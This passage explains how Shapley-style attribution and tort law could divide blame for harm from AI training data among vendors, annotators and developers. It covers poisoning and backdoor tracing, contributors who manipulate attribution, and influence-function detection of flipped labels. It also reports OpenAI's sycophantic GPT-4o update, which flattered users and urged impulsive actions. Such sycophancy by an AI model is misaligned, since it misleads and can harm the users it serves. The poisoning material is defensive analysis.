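The same arithmetic applies when an investigator screens people or firms. Suppose a developer has data from 1,000 owners, five of whom are malicious, and a tracing method catches 95% of malicious owners and wrongly flags 1% of honest ones. It will flag about 5 malicious owners (0.95 × 5) and about 10 honest ones (0.01 × 995). Only about a third of the flagged owners are malicious, despite the method's low error rates. The table shows how this share depends on the two rates.

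| Malicious owners caught | Honest owners flagged | True accusations | False accusations | Chance that an accused owner is malicious |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 1% | 4.8 | 10.0 | 32% |
| 95% | 0.1% | 4.8 | 1.0 | 83% |
| 95% | 3.8% | 4.8 | 37.8 | 11% |
| 35% | 0.1% | 1.8 | 1.0 | 64% |

The third row uses FLForensics's highest false-positive rate across its 15 main tests, and the last row is close to UTrace's result for a backdoor that one owner planted with correctly labelled data. Published tests look more reassuring because they include far more culprits. If 200 of the 1,000 owners were malicious, a method with the rates in the first row would correctly flag 190 of them and wrongly flag 8 innocent owners.

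The risk of falsely accusing an honest contributor also grows with each investigation. If a developer investigates 20 incidents with a 1% false-positive rate and independent errors, an honest contributor has an 18% chance of being falsely accused at least once.

A second test with the same error rates would reduce the 10 false accusations to about 0.1 and keep 4.5 of the true ones, provided its errors were independent of the first test's. Two gradient-based tests are unlikely to be independent, since an honest owner with unusual data may fail both for the same reason. Checking account records, or retraining the model without the data of all the suspects, would be a better second test. Until an owner has also failed one of these checks, a flag justifies further questions but not a penalty.

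These figures also depend on the incident being real. UTrace and CodeTracer both assume that users' reports are honest, so somebody could invent a mistake to incriminate a competitor. Gao and colleagues suggest that a person review the reports. The developer should also reproduce the mistake on the released model before tracing it.

### Contributors who manipulate their shares

A contributor can also act in bad faith by arranging its data to change the shares of responsibility, for example by splitting the data among several accounts, as in a shell company attack. Burnat and Davidson (2026), in *Quotient Semivalues for False-Name-Resistant Data Attribution*, prove that no payment rule can give every account its exact Shapley value and also guarantee that splitting never increases a contributor's total payment. Their proof uses a single example, restated here in terms of harm. Sources A and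 B cause 30 points of harm, but only in combination. A's supplier then splits its data among several accounts, all of which are necessary for the harm.

| A's accounts | A's total Shapley value | A's total Banzhaf value |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 15 | 15 |
| 2 | 20 | 15 |
| 3 | 22.5 | 11.3 |
| 4 | 24 | 7.5 |

If the shares are payments, a supplier gains from this split under the Shapley value and loses by splitting into three or more accounts under the Banzhaf value. These effects are reversed if the shares are blame, so a supplier with four accounts avoids half of its Banzhaf share. Rescaling the Banzhaf values to add up to 30 removes this advantage in this example, because every account then gets the same share as under the Shapley value.

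A contributor can also raise its Shapley value by copying its data. *Replication-Robust Payoff-Allocation for Machine Learning Data Markets* (2020) proves that a contributor who enters a copy of its data under a second name never lowers its total Shapley payoff, provided that each source adds less value as the pool grows and a copy adds none. *Collaborative Machine Learning Markets with Data-Replication-Robust Payments* (2019) reports an experiment in which two parties supplied images of handwritten digits. As one party added copies of its data, its combined Shapley value rose and the honest party's fell. Replacing model accuracy with a different measure of value removed this advantage.

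A contributor who expects blame gains if its harmful examples also appear in another contributor's data, but not if it copies them within its own. In the duplicates case, for example, B's similar bad answers halved A's share. An investigator who finds matching examples from two vendors should therefore ask which vendor had them first.

Burnat and Davidson propose calculating shares for clusters of matching examples instead of for accounts. Their method reduces the copies in each cluster to one representative, then divides the cluster's value among the accounts that supplied it. They simulated a market in which one provider split its data among several accounts and added copies. The provider's total was 1.74 times the honest level under the ordinary Shapley value and 0.96 times with clustering. When the provider split its data without copying anything, its total was about 1.6 times the honest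 level with or without clustering by similarity. A looser definition of similarity raised the total to 1.84 times, because it merged the data of unrelated providers. The total returned to the honest level only when the accounts' ownership was known, so an investigator also needs company and payment records.

Contributors can also alter the examples themselves. *Adversarial Attacks on Data Attribution* (Wang, Deng and colleagues, 2024) studied a scheme that pays for the 100 most influential training examples for each test item. In the experiments, a provider that made small changes to its examples but left the labels correct received between 185% and 644% of what it would have been paid for the unaltered examples. The figures were 195% and 286% in the two tests with Data Shapley. Random changes of the same size had much less effect.

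Keeping the test questions secret is not enough protection, because the provider in Wang and colleagues' attacks never saw them. Switching to another attribution method may not help either, because they designed one attack against a simple method and it also worked against three others. They only tried to raise shares, but a contributor who expects blame might use similar changes to look less influential. A retraining check on the whole source is probably the best safeguard, since it measures the harm directly.

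### Developers who investigate their own models

A developer has more ways to bias the result than any contributor. It usually chooses the harm score, the baseline and the list of sources, and Diehl and Wilson showed that it is possible to search through defensible scores for one that favours a chosen party. The developer also holds the records. FLForensics works only if the server that keeps them is honest, and CodeTracer is a tool for the company that runs the model. Yet that company may be at fault, for instance for skipping its own checks or, as with Olmo 3's sycophancy, for how it paired the answers. If it includes only data sources in the calculation, all of the harm will be attributed to its suppliers.

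An investigator whom both sides accept should have access to the data, the starting model and the training code, and enough computing time to repeat the main comparisons. This would reveal whether the developer had chosen a harm score or baseline because of the result it gave, but not whether the developer had altered the data before handing it over.

Sealed records would make such alterations detectable. When a vendor delivers a file, both sides can sign and keep its cryptographic hash, a short code that changes if anyone alters the file. The developer can deposit hashes of its filtering settings, saved models and batch logs with a third party before releasing the model. The parties can seal the harm score and test questions in the same way before anyone calculates a share. A hash proves only that a record has not changed since it was sealed, so a log that was false from the start would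 still pass. Rerunning the training between two saved models could expose some false logs.

Accused contributors should have a right of reply because they may know things the logs don't record, such as a stolen password or an honest reason for submitting many pictures of birds. Before anyone withholds payment or warns other buyers, the accused contributor should see the examples behind its score, the method's error rates and the number of contributors screened. Annotators may already have a legal right to contest such decisions.

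UTrace makes it hard for a data owner to answer an accusation because it hides the scores of individual examples to protect privacy, so the owner learns only that its overall score was too high. The system could show each owner the scores of its own examples. But UTrace also allows owners to delete their data, and those who have done so can no longer check the scores. This is a good reason to keep a sealed copy of the data wherever privacy law permits.

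## Turning causal shares into legal shares

A contributor who poisoned its data on purpose has little ground to object to paying. But most contributors to a harmful model will have been careless at worst, and many will have done nothing wrong. A causal share doesn't reflect these differences in fault, so a court needs further rules to turn a share of 12 points into a sum of money.

### What the law adds to causation

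Private law generally makes someone pay for a loss only if they owed the victim a duty, broke it, and thereby caused a kind of loss that a reasonable person could have foreseen. The foreseeability requirement protects a supplier of sound medical answers who had no reason to expect that a developer would mix them with bad ones. Some rules, such as strict liability for certain defective products, don't require fault.

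The breach itself must also have caused the loss. Lando and Schweizer (2021), in *Causation and the Incentives of Multiple Injurers*, describe a cricket ground whose owner should have built a ten-foot wall but built a nine-foot one. If a ball clears the wall at eleven feet and hits somebody, the breach did not cause the injury, because a ten-foot wall would not have stopped the ball either. Similarly, if a vendor skipped an agreed check that would have missed the error anyway, skipping it did not cause the wrong dose.

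The legal test of causation also determines the baseline for a Shapley calculation. In another of Lando and Schweizer's examples, two firms are each allowed to emit 10 units of pollution, but A emits 15 and B emits 25. The harm is the square of total emissions, or 1,600. It would have been 400 if both firms had kept to the limit. The table applies the Shapley formula to these figures.

| Compared with | Harm to divide | A's share | B's share |
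|---|---|---|---|
| Both firms emitting the permitted 10 units | 1,200 | 300 | 900 |
| Neither firm emitting anything | 1,600 | 600 | 1,000 |

Lando and Schweizer report near agreement among scholars that courts compare a negligent act with a careful one, as in the first row. For training data, this favours using a model trained on acceptable data as the baseline.

It may be hard to work out what would have happened if a party had been careful. As Lando and Schweizer read the American rules, once a victim proves that a party's negligence caused part of a loss, that party must provide the evidence needed to divide the loss. Otherwise the law treats the party as having caused all of it. A vendor that wants to pay only its own share may therefore need the developer's starting model and data to compare what happened with what careful conduct would have led to.

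### Who pays the victim

Suppose a harmful model costs patients 3 million, of which vendor A's share is 2 million and vendor B's is 1 million. Under several liability, each vendor owes the patients only its own share. If B is bankrupt, the patients recover 2 million and lose the rest.

Under joint and several liability, the patients can collect the full 3 million from either vendor, but only once. If A pays, it can claim 1 million from B. *Economic Analysis of Joint and Several Liability* explains that this rule moves the risk of one defendant's insolvency from the victim to the defendants who can pay.

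Under joint and several liability, Shapley shares therefore matter mainly at the recourse stage. The patients can recover damages without them and shouldn't have to wait while the vendors argue about interactions between datasets. Under several liability, the shares affect the patients directly, so an error in the calculation could leave the patients undercompensated.

Some systems, such as US federal antitrust law, do not let a company that pays the victims recover anything from the other companies responsible. The victims' choice of whom to sue then determines who bears the loss, and the causal shares have no effect.

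Shares can also matter when one party settles early. In European cartel cases, a settlement reduces the victim's claim against the remaining defendants by the settling firm's share of responsibility. Napel and Welter (2022), in *Relative Responsibility for Cartel Damages*, point out that the Shapley value suits this situation because, if some parties have already paid their Shapley shares, recalculating the division among the rest leaves their shares unchanged.

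### Combining causation with fault

*How to Share Joint Liability* (Dehez and Ferey, 2013) gives courts a way to account for both causation and misconduct. It starts with the potential damage of each group of wrongdoers, which is the damage the group would have caused without the others. A group's additional damage is the total damage minus what the others would have caused without it.

A judgment is acceptable if every group pays at least its potential damage (what it would have caused alone) and no more than its additional damage (what it adds to the damage the others would have caused without it). Game theorists call the set of acceptable judgments the core. Suppose A's data alone would have caused a loss of 1 million, B's data alone nothing, and the two together 3 million. A must then pay between 1 and 3 million, B must pay between 0 and 2 million, and their payments must total 3 million.

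To choose one of these divisions, the court can give each wrongdoer a weight for fault and calculate a weighted Shapley value. Dehez (2015), in *On Harsanyi Dividends and Asymmetric Values*, writes party i's share in a form equivalent to

φᵢ = Σ [ wᵢ / w(T) ] × Δ(T)

where the sum runs over every group T that includes i, wᵢ is the party's weight, and w(T) is the total weight of the group. Δ(T) is the part of the damage that arises only when the whole group is present. For A alone it is 1 million, for B alone it is zero, and for the two together it is the remaining 2 million.

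| Fault weights, A to B | A pays (millions) | B pays (millions) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 to 0 | 3 | 0 |
| 1 to 1 | 2 | 1 |
| 1 to 3 | 1.5 | 1.5 |
| 1 to 9 | 1.2 | 1.8 |
| 0 to 1 | 1 | 2 |

Equal weights give the ordinary Shapley value. If A has a weight of 1 and B a weight of 3, A pays the 1 million it would have caused alone plus a quarter of the 2 million they caused jointly, and B pays the other three quarters of the 2 million.

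In Dehez and Ferey's method, fault affects only the division of jointly caused damage, so A pays for at least the damage it would have caused alone and B pays for no more than its data added. Multiplying each ordinary Shapley share by the party's fault weight and rescaling the results to add up to 3 million might seem simpler, but it doesn't guarantee this. With weights of 1 to 9, A would pay about 0.55 million, less than the damage it would have caused alone, and B would pay the remaining 2.45 million or so, more than its data added.

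In the last row of the table, A still pays 1 million, even though its weight of zero suggests that it did nothing wrong. A court can use the weights to compare wrongdoers but not to identify them, so it should remove blameless contributors from the list of parties before it calculates anything.

A court has to set the weights, because the mathematics doesn't determine them. It has to judge, for example, whether ignoring a known error is three times as serious as skipping a routine check, and its answer can change what a contributor owes as much as any of the measurements can.

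### The American two-step process

Ferey and Dehez argue in *Multiple Causation, Apportionment, and the Shapley Value* (2016) that some courts already reason this way. They focus on the third *Restatement of Torts*, a guide to American law by the American Law Institute, a private body of legal experts.

The *Restatement* recommends that a court first divide the damage by causation into indivisible parts, then assign percentages of responsibility for each part to the people who caused it. In one of the *Restatement*'s examples, a careless driver hits a guardrail, a defective door opens, and the passenger falls out. The driver alone pays for the injuries that the passenger would have suffered with the door closed. The driver and the car's manufacturer share the cost of the additional injuries according to their responsibility.

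If the crash alone would have caused damage of 1 million and the open door added 2 million, the calculation is the same as for vendors A and B, with the percentages of responsibility as the fault weights. According to Bruno Deffains, the economist who introduced a 2022 reissue of Ferey and Dehez's paper, French law combines the same two elements by dividing a loss among wrongdoers according to the seriousness of their fault and their causal role.

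Ferey and Dehez also analyse an English case from 2001, Webb v Barclays Bank. Mrs Webb fell on her employer's badly maintained forecourt, and a hospital trust later gave her negligent advice to have her leg amputated. The bank settled her whole claim for £165,953 and sought to recover money from the trust. The Court of Appeal attributed £53,945 to the fall and £112,008 to the amputation. It held the bank 25% responsible for the amputation because the fall had brought her to the hospital. The bank therefore bore £81,947 and the trust £84,006, which matches a weighted Shapley value with weights of 25% for the bank and 75% for the trust.

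The case shows that the court divided the damage by causation before considering fault, but the match with the formula does not show that it had the Shapley value in mind. Ferey and Dehez note that, in cases like this, every acceptable judgment corresponds to some set of weights. The court could therefore have chosen 10% or 60% for the bank and still matched the formula. A French project funded by the research agency ANR planned a broader test of whether the axioms could explain the decisions in a database of appeal court cases.

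### Why pooled data is harder

Ferey and Dehez's main model covers sequential harms, in which each wrongdoer makes an existing injury worse. The order of events is known, and removing one wrongdoer also removes all the later damage. If Mrs Webb had not fallen, she would not have received the bad advice. A court therefore needs to know only how much damage each wrongdoer added at their point in the sequence.

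A developer usually mixes data from many sources, so the sources may have no meaningful order, and if one is missing, the others can still cause harm. The court may then need an estimate of the harm from every combination of sources. Ferey and Dehez describe a similar difficulty in asbestos cases where a worker inhaled fibres from several companies' products. If one company's asbestos were removed, the others' would still raise the risk of disease. They suggest using epidemiological models to estimate the expected harm from each combination, much as someone investigating training data would use retrained models.

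When harmful sources duplicate each other, there may be no acceptable judgment. If A's data alone and B's data alone would each cause the full loss of 3 million, an acceptable judgment would have to charge each vendor at least 3 million, but the payments must total 3 million. The ordinary Shapley value still splits the loss equally.

Dehez warns that under the weighted version, a party's share may fall as its weight rises when effects overlap. If duplicate vendors A and B have fault weights of 1 and 3, the formula first charges each vendor 3 million, then subtracts the 3 million overlap in proportion to the weights. A pays 2.25 million and B only 0.75 million, even though B was three times as much at fault. Inverting the weights for the overlap corrects this, so A pays 0.75 million and B pays 2.25 million. An investigator should therefore check whether the sources add to or duplicate each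 other's harm before applying any weights.

### Cartel damages

The closest practical field is compensation for price-fixing. Members of a cartel are jointly and severally liable under EU law, so a customer can sue any one of them for the whole overcharge. Under a 2014 directive, the firm that pays can recover from the others according to their "relative responsibility for the harm caused". National law determines how to measure this responsibility, and the directive mentions turnover, market share and role in the cartel as possible criteria.

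Napel and Welter argue for the Shapley value. They define v(S) as the overcharge that customers would have paid if only the firms in S had colluded. A single firm cannot form a cartel, so v(S) is zero when S contains only one firm. In a two-firm cartel, either firm could have prevented the overcharge by refusing to take part, so the two bear equal responsibility, however different their sizes.

An earlier paper, *Responsibility-based allocation of cartel damages* (Napel and Welter, 2017), contains an example with three firms. Firms 1 and 2 sell similar products, while firm 3's product is rather different. A customer buys ten units from firm 1 and overpays by 375 in total. The last row of the table comes from solving the paper's price equations for every possible two-firm cartel and applying the Shapley formula.

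| Rule for dividing the overcharge | Firm 1 | Firm 2 | Firm 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal shares | 33.3% | 33.3% | 33.3% |
| Revenue during the cartel | 18.9% | 46.0% | 35.1% |
| Units sold during the cartel | 14.8% | 38.3% | 47.0% |
| Profit during the cartel | 16.3% | 46.2% | 37.6% |
| Shapley value | 46% | 45% | 9% |

The customer's overcharge would have fallen from 37.5 per unit to about 28 without firm 3, and to less than 2 if either of the other two firms had been absent. The rules based on revenue, sales and profit nevertheless assign firm 3 more than a third of the loss. Napel and Welter also object to using profit because benefiting from a harm is different from causing it, and a firm outside the cartel may benefit most.

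In simulations for a 2022 paper, no measure of market share reliably substituted for the Shapley value. Dividing liability among vendors by the number of examples or tokens they supplied is the equivalent shortcut for training data, and it is likely to be just as unreliable.

The main practical objection is that nobody can observe the cartels that did not form. Napel and Welter quote a practitioner, Ben Bornemann, who thinks the necessary data would be almost impossible to obtain in most real cases. They reply that even crude estimates can help. In a companion study, simply classifying each possible cartel as able or unable to sustain a significant overcharge worked surprisingly well. Investigators of training data are better placed, at least with a small model, because they can retrain it to produce the missing comparisons.

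No court is known to have calculated Shapley shares, in a cartel case or any other, although unreported decisions and settlements are hard to survey. Responsibility is also easier to divide among cartel members in one respect, because they all broke the same law, whereas data contributors may have had different duties or none.

### Incentives for careful data work

The rule for dividing a past loss also affects how carefully vendors check their data in future. Suppose two vendors, A and B, can each check their data for 0.5 million, and unchecked data from either or both will cause a loss of 3 million. Under the "but for" test, neither is liable if both skip the check, because the loss would have happened even if one of them had checked. If B is going to skip the check anyway, A gains nothing by spending 0.5 million on its own check.

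The legal economist Steven Shavell pointed out in 1980 that careful conduct is also stable under this test. If B checks its data and A doesn't, A alone causes the loss and must pay for all of it. Lando and Schweizer accept this result but show that there can be a second, worse outcome in which everyone is careless because everyone else is. This can happen only when the harms overlap, so that the parties' individual effects on the total harm add up to less than the total.

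The Shapley value removes the bad outcome. If both vendors skip the check, each pays 1.5 million, so A would save 1 million by checking its data even if B did not. Lando and Schweizer prove that the Shapley value gives the right incentives when the parties act at the same time and are liable for negligence. The NESS test does too, but Lando and Schweizer prefer the Shapley value, partly because of the axioms it satisfies.

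For sequential harms, Ferey and Dehez report that efficient deterrence can require wrongdoers to pay more in total than the victims lost. In the example with A and B, A might have to pay 3 million and B 2 million for a loss of 3 million. They consider this unfair and suggest that a court could instead choose whichever acceptable judgment gives the best incentives. If B could have checked its data much more cheaply than A, for instance, the court could charge B the maximum of 2 million.

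Vendors may also have little idea who else is supplying the developer or how careful those suppliers are. The "but for" test already gives a vendor a reason to check its data if it doesn't expect that data to duplicate anyone else's. The incentive argument for the Shapley value is therefore strongest when vendors know that others are selling similar data.

### Causing a harm and being able to prevent it

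In *A Game-Theoretic Account of Responsibility Allocation*, Baier, Funke and Majumdar distinguish causal responsibility, which is having caused an outcome, from strategic responsibility, which is having knowingly been able to prevent it. They imagine two players who each choose heads or tails without seeing the other's choice, where the bad outcome is a mismatch. If the choices don't match, each player is causally responsible, because either could have avoided the mismatch by choosing differently. But neither knew which choice would avoid it, so only the two together, sharing what they knew, had a strategy that was sure to work.

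In a variation, a third player sees the result of a coin toss before choosing a side. If that player fails to match it, he alone is strategically responsible, because he had the information he needed and the power to act on it.

The developer is often in the third player's position, because it can test the combined data before release. If the tests revealed the wrong doses and the developer released the model anyway, it deserves a much higher fault weight than suppliers who could not have known, even if its causal share is modest. A vendor who knew about its own bad answers could also have prevented the harm, so the developer's position doesn't excuse that vendor.

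### Objections to using Shapley shares in law

One objection is that the efficiency axiom makes the parties bear the whole loss, even if some of it was nobody's fault. The investigator can answer this by choosing a baseline that counts only the avoidable part. *Counterfactual Reasoning for Causal Responsibility Attribution in Probabilistic Multi-Agent Systems* does this for two self-driving cars that approach a junction in snow and fail to brake. The crash is certain, but even if both cars had braked, the chance of a crash would have been 12%. The method therefore divides only the remaining 0.88, assigning 0.64 to the car that had an 80% chance of stopping and 0.24 to the car that had a 40% chance.

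Likewise, vendors should not have to pay for harm that a model trained on acceptable data would still cause. To recover that part of their loss, the patients would need another legal ground, such as strict liability for the developer. This reply works only if the list of parties is complete. If a hospital promised to have a doctor review the model's answers and then didn't, leaving the hospital out would shift its part of the loss onto the vendors and the developer.

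Negative shares are harder to fit into the law. Lando and Schweizer describe a doctor who prescribes the wrong drug and a nurse who carelessly forgets to give it, which saves the patient's life. The patient still suffers a setback from going untreated. If the setback costs 2 million and the drug would have caused a death valued at 10 million, then under the Shapley value the doctor pays 5 million and the nurse receives 3 million. A court seems unlikely to reward the nurse for negligence or to charge the doctor more than twice the actual loss.

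Lando and Schweizer think a theory of causation should include such accidental benefits, but they found no real cases of this kind. Ferey and Dehez exclude offsetting benefits from their model. Exclusion seems better for compensation, as it did for the innocent supplier of safety examples. A negligent party with a negative share should pay nothing and receive nothing. The remaining parties' shares must then be reduced to add up to the actual loss.

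The most serious objection is that a positive causal share does not create a duty to the people harmed. Someone whose forum joke about doses a developer collected from the web without asking owes no evident duty to the patients of a medical chatbot built years later. The reply is to leave such people out of the list of parties and treat their text as part of the background, just as nobody assigned a share of Mrs Webb's damages to the childhood polio that had already weakened her leg.

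Even if the web authors are left out, a vendor need not pay for the harm their text would have caused anyway. Ferey and Dehez discuss Dillon v Twin State, a 1932 American case in which a boy fell from a bridge and grabbed an electric company's badly placed wires, which killed him. The court greatly reduced the company's liability because the fall alone would have injured or killed him. If scraped forum posts alone would have caused a loss of 1 million and a vendor's bad data raised it to 3 million, the vendor should likewise pay at most 2 million.

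Who bears the other 1 million depends on the developer, who chose to use the posts. If a competent developer would have filtered them out, the developer can take the forum's place in the calculation. With equal fault weights, the developer would pay 2 million and the vendor 1 million. If no reasonable filter would have caught the posts, the vendor should pay 2 million, and the patients must bear the remaining loss unless the developer is strictly liable.

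## Applying the rules to annotators

If annotators' labels teach a model to repeat wrong doses, a Shapley calculation can assign each annotator a causal share. An annotator's responsibility for that share, like a developer's, depends on what they knew and could control.

### Following a bad instruction

Suppose that under a developer's guidelines, annotators must prefer answers that name a definite dose, and an annotator ranks a confident wrong answer above a cautious one. The label helped cause the harm, but whoever wrote the guidelines decided what the model would learn from the labels. The annotator saw only one pair of answers at a time. An investigator should therefore count the guidelines as part of the developer's method (or the vendor's, if the vendor wrote them) and compare the model with one trained on labels made under sound guidelines.

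China takes this approach in a national standard from its market regulator, SAMR, *Cybersecurity technology—Generative artificial intelligence data annotation security specification* (2025), in force since 1 November 2025. The standard defines the organiser of annotation work as the person or body directly responsible for its quality. The organiser must write rules that include good and bad examples and explain how to recognise unsafe content and wrong labels. It must also train annotators, test them and suspend those who fail.

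Following instructions doesn't excuse everything an annotator does. *Porn, dog poo and social media snaps* (Down, 2026) is a Guardian report on Outlier, a platform on which Scale AI pays people to train AI systems. The Guardian had seen a task that required workers to choose photos from people's Facebook accounts and sort them by the person's age. Some assignments involved children's accounts. A worker can see what is wrong with that without knowing anything about the wider project, though whoever designed the task is much more at fault.

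An annotator's responsibility also depends on their expertise. Outlier recruits specialists in fields such as medicine, and a doctor hired to check doses is well placed to notice a dangerous guideline. It seems fair to expect the doctor to report it, but not to hold the doctor responsible for the model's behaviour if the developer ignores the report.

### Honest disagreement

Two careful people can rank the same answers differently. *Understanding Impact of Human Feedback via Influence Functions* (Min, Lee and colleagues, 2025) reports that people's ratings of how flattering a model's answers were had an agreement of 0.40, on a scale where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement.

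An annotator who gives an honest opinion on such a question isn't at fault, even if most colleagues disagree. The organiser can discover the disagreement by collecting several labels for each item, and it decides how to handle it. Under the Chinese standard, an arbitrator settles conflicts between annotators and records each decision. The model then learns from the arbitrator's choice. A developer who collects only one opinion on a contested question risks getting an unusual one.

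Docking annotators' pay for disagreeing with the majority would encourage them to guess what the others will choose. They would then disagree less often, and the developer would lose its best warning that a question is contested.

### Careless work

An annotator who clicks through medical answers without reading them is at fault, because paying attention is within their control. But the organiser usually decides how much time annotators get for each task and whether anyone checks their work.

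In an invented example, a careless annotator makes 50 errors in 1,000 labels, where a careful one would make 20. Review by a second person would catch 80% of the errors, but the vendor skips it to save money.

| Errors that reach the model | Vendor reviews the labels | Vendor skips the review |
|---|---|---|
| Careful annotator | 4 | 20 |
| Careless annotator | 10 | 50 |

The annotator's carelessness and the vendor's failure to review the labels together produce 46 more errors than careful work with a proper review. The carelessness adds 6 errors if the vendor reviews the labels and 30 if it doesn't, so the annotator's Shapley share is the average, 18. The failure to review adds 16 errors if the annotator is careful and 40 if not, so the vendor's share is 28. The vendor has the larger share even though the annotator made every error. These shares are calculated before a court considers which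 of them was more at fault.

The Chinese standard does not let the same person label and review a task. At least one reviewer must approve each safety label, and the organiser must discard a batch of safety labels if more than 5% fail the check. When someone corrects a label, the log must record both versions, who made each one and when. Such a log can incriminate annotators, but it can also protect them by showing that everyone on a project made the same error, in which case the likely cause is the guidelines or the schedule.

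However, a failed check under this standard does not always mean careless work. CSET, a Georgetown University research centre that translated the draft, notes that the draft's definition of safety included censoring criticism of Communist Party rule. The standard is formally voluntary, but a companion standard that refers to it supports the registration of AI services in China.

### Deliberate sabotage

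An annotator who reverses labels on purpose has knowledge and control, and deserves most of the blame. The attack is simple and could be powerful, given how much swapping labels changed Olmo 2's behaviour. But an annotator who always prefers the longer answer may be sabotaging the data, rushing, or sincerely judging longer answers to be more helpful.

The account holder may not be the person who did the work. A reporter for AlgorithmWatch's *Scams and Shadow Workers* joined a messaging group whose organiser offered "verified Outlier accounts" based in the United States, Canada and the Philippines. An investigator therefore needs evidence of both who used the account and what they intended before accusing anyone of sabotage. Sabotage doesn't excuse a vendor who skipped the review that would have caught it.

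### Finding biased labels

Min and colleagues tested whether influence functions could find biased preference labels. They took two sets of 15,000 preference pairs from a public Anthropic dataset. In one they reversed 6.56% of the labels to favour longer answers, and in the other 4.17% to favour more flattering ones. They then trained a reward model on each set.

The researchers used small sets of trusted pairs to look for the reversed labels. The set for length contained 2,629 pairs in which the better answer was shorter, and the set for flattery contained 171 pairs in which the better answer was less flattering. They used an influence function to estimate how much each training label worsened the reward model's predictions on the trusted pairs, then flagged the labels that seemed to do the most damage.

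The first two rows of the table give the chance that a method ranks a random reversed label as more suspicious than a random untouched one. Guessing would score 0.5.

| | Length | Flattery |
|---|---|---|
| Influence functions | 0.800 | 0.711 |
| Best of four other scoring methods | 0.616 | 0.585 |
| Untouched labels flagged in order to catch 80% of reversed ones | 34% | 51% |

Influence functions also outperformed GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 Pro, which judged the pairs directly. But as the last row shows, catching 80% of the reversed labels in the length test would mean flagging about 790 of them along with 4,700 untouched ones. Searches for poisoners have the same base-rate problem, although here some of the untouched labels were probably wrong to begin with.

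The researchers then repeated the search on the original data, without reversing anything. Four people, two of whom had co-written the paper, judged the 100 most suspicious labels and 100 random ones for each kind of bias. They chose the more helpful and honest answer in each pair without seeing the original label.

| Labels judged | Wrong | Right | Tie |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 flagged for length | 47 | 38 | 15 |
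| 100 random, length data | 13 | 69 | 18 |
| 100 flagged for flattery | 55 | 36 | 9 |
| 100 random, flattery data | 33 | 59 | 8 |

A label flagged for length was more than three times as likely to be wrong as a random one, so the method does find real problems. However, the judges agreed with the label or considered it a tie in 53 of the 100 flags for length, and in 45 of those for flattery. About half of the flags were therefore mistaken or unproven, even though these were the most suspicious of 15,000 labels. A longer list would probably include a higher proportion of sound labels.

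### What a flag justifies

A developer can tolerate many mistaken flags when cleaning data. In the length test with reversed labels, Min and colleagues switched the most suspicious 9.84% of labels and retrained the reward model. Its accuracy rose from 50% to 64% on pairs where the shorter answer was better, but fell from 45% to 38% on pairs where the longer answer was better.

If a vendor docked an annotator's pay for every flagged label, about half of the deductions would be for sound or debatable work. The number of flags is also a poor basis for dismissal, because a person who labels more pairs tends to collect more flags.

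A fairer test is to draw a random sample of the annotator's labels, mix it with colleagues' work on the same tasks, and have reviewers judge it without knowing who labelled what. Ties should not count as errors. Luck still matters with a sample of 100. If the usual error rate is 13%, as in the random labels from the length data, about 3% of ordinary annotators, or roughly 30 on a platform with 1,000, will have 20 or more errors.

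The choice of trusted pairs can also determine who looks biased. When Min and colleagues used pairs in which the longer answer was better, the length score fell from 0.800 to 0.202, and the method tended to rank the untouched labels as more suspicious than the reversed ones. An annotator told to reward thorough answers should not lose pay because someone later tested the labels against a preference for short ones.

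Coaching is a better use of the scores, because a mistaken flag then wastes only a few minutes. Min and colleagues simulated an expert who marked answers down for length and a novice who gave extra credit for it. The novice's labels agreed with the expert's about 73% of the time at first, and adjusting the novice's priorities in response to the influence scores raised agreement by 15.8%. About 50 pairs labelled by the expert were enough. No real annotators took part, so it is still unclear whether people would learn as readily from such feedback.

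### Harm from reasonable ratings

Ratings that nobody would call wrong can also lead to harm. In April 2025 OpenAI released an update that made GPT-4o noticeably more sycophantic. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes the updated model as validating users' doubts, fuelling anger and urging impulsive actions. The company completed the release on 25 April and began reversing it three days later.

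OpenAI trains its models with several reward signals, each with its own weight. The update added a signal based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings that ChatGPT users give to answers. This and other changes had each looked beneficial separately, but OpenAI's early assessment was that together they weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

Some invented figures show how this can happen. Suppose a candid answer scores 0.9 on the main signal and 0.6 on user ratings, while a flattering answer scores 0.6 and 0.8. If w is the weight on user ratings, training favours the flattering answer when

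0.6(1 − w) + 0.8w > 0.9(1 − w) + 0.6w

which means when w is above 0.6. The ratings are the same at every weight, so the developer's choice of w determines which answer training favours.

A user who gives a thumbs-up to a kind answer is truthfully reporting that they liked it. They don't know how much weight the rating will have, and they may not think of it as training data. OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* reported 500 million weekly ChatGPT users. If a million of them had rated answers and each counted as a source, plain Data Shapley could divide responsibility for the harm into a million tiny shares and assign none to OpenAI. It makes more sense to treat the reward weights as part of the developer's method and compare them with the weights used before the update.

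OpenAI also had some warning, since several expert testers thought the model's behaviour felt slightly off. But its release process had no test for sycophancy, and it went ahead because its other tests looked good and the users who tried the model liked it. OpenAI later said this was the wrong call and wrote that "it's ultimately our responsibility to interpret that feedback correctly". Its account doesn't report any retraining to isolate the effect of the ratings, so their exact contribution is unknown. The conclusion about responsibility doesn't depend on that contribution, because OpenAI chose all the signals and how to weight them.

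### Employees and contractors

In most legal systems, an employer must compensate people whom its employees carelessly harm in the course of their work. If the vendor employs the careless annotator in the example, the vendor would therefore be responsible for the annotator's 18 errors as well as its own 28. Countries differ on whether the employer can then recover money from the employee, and many allow it only for serious fault.

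This rule generally doesn't cover independent contractors. SOMO, a Dutch research organisation, distinguishes outsourcing firms such as Appen and Sama, which typically employ or contract workers, from platforms such as Scale AI and Mercor, which pay large pools of online workers by the project or task. A contractor may in theory be held personally responsible for work that someone else specified, timed and checked.

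The contractor label for annotators may not survive a legal challenge. The more closely a company controls the work, the weaker its case for calling the worker independent. *Scale AI under fire in suit filed by former worker* (2024) reports on a proposed class action in California that accused Scale AI of misclassifying its workers. The EU's Platform Work Directive of 2024 presumes employment when the facts show that a platform directs and controls the work, though the platform can try to rebut that presumption. Member states had until 2 December 2026 to write the directive into national law.

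In practice, annotators are more likely to lose their pay or their account than to be sued. In AlgorithmWatch's *The AI Revolution Comes With the Exploitation of Gig Workers*, a worker in India describes comparing pairs of AI answers for Outlier and waiting for $20 to $30 in wages. Outlier then emailed the worker about a policy breach and suspended the account. The worker says they received no proper explanation and no money. Outlier replied to AlgorithmWatch but didn't answer its specific questions.

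### Access to records and automated decisions

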